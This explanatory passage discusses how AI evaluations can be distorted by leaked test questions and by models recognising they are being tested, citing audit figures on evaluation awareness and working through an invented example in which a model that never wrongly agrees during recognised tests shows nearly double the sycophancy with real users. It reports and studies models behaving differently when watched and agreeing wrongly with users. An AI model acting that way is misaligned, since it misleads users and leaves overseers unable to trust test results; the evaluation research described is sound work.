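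Testers can partly protect against both problems. When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it removed saturated questions and compared 86 models' results on its public and private questions. Models should have done better on the public questions if developers had trained on them, but the average net score was 0.2 points lower on those questions, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated. As another precaution, OpenAI built several of its alignment tests for Astra after training had finished.

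Keeping test questions private doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. A model that behaves better during tests could seem less sycophantic than it is with real users. In Anthropic's June 2026 results, Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, so test awareness could account for some of its lower sycophancy.

Anthropic has since looked for this awareness inside its models. An investigator who can read the model's internal activations reviews each test conversation, and a judge scores how much awareness of the test affected the model's behaviour. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's conversations in a broad behavioural audit scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score that high means the model treated the situation as a test and this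 influenced a real choice. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an audit finds wrongful agreement in 4% of conversations, but the model recognises the test in 43% of them and never wrongly agrees when it does. All the failures then come from the other 57%, where the rate is 4%/0.57, or about 7%. The true rate with users would be nearly twice the measured one. If recognising the test made no difference to agreement, the 4% figure would be right.

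Tests built from real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's work to estimate how the model would behave as a coding agent. A developer could similarly test for sycophancy by replaying past conversations in which users stated checkable false beliefs and seeing how a new model replied. OpenAI's factuality test already uses real conversations, but only ones in which a user noticed a mistake. A sycophancy test would also need conversations in which the user was wrong but happy with the answer, and the developer would have to find them without relying on users' complaints.
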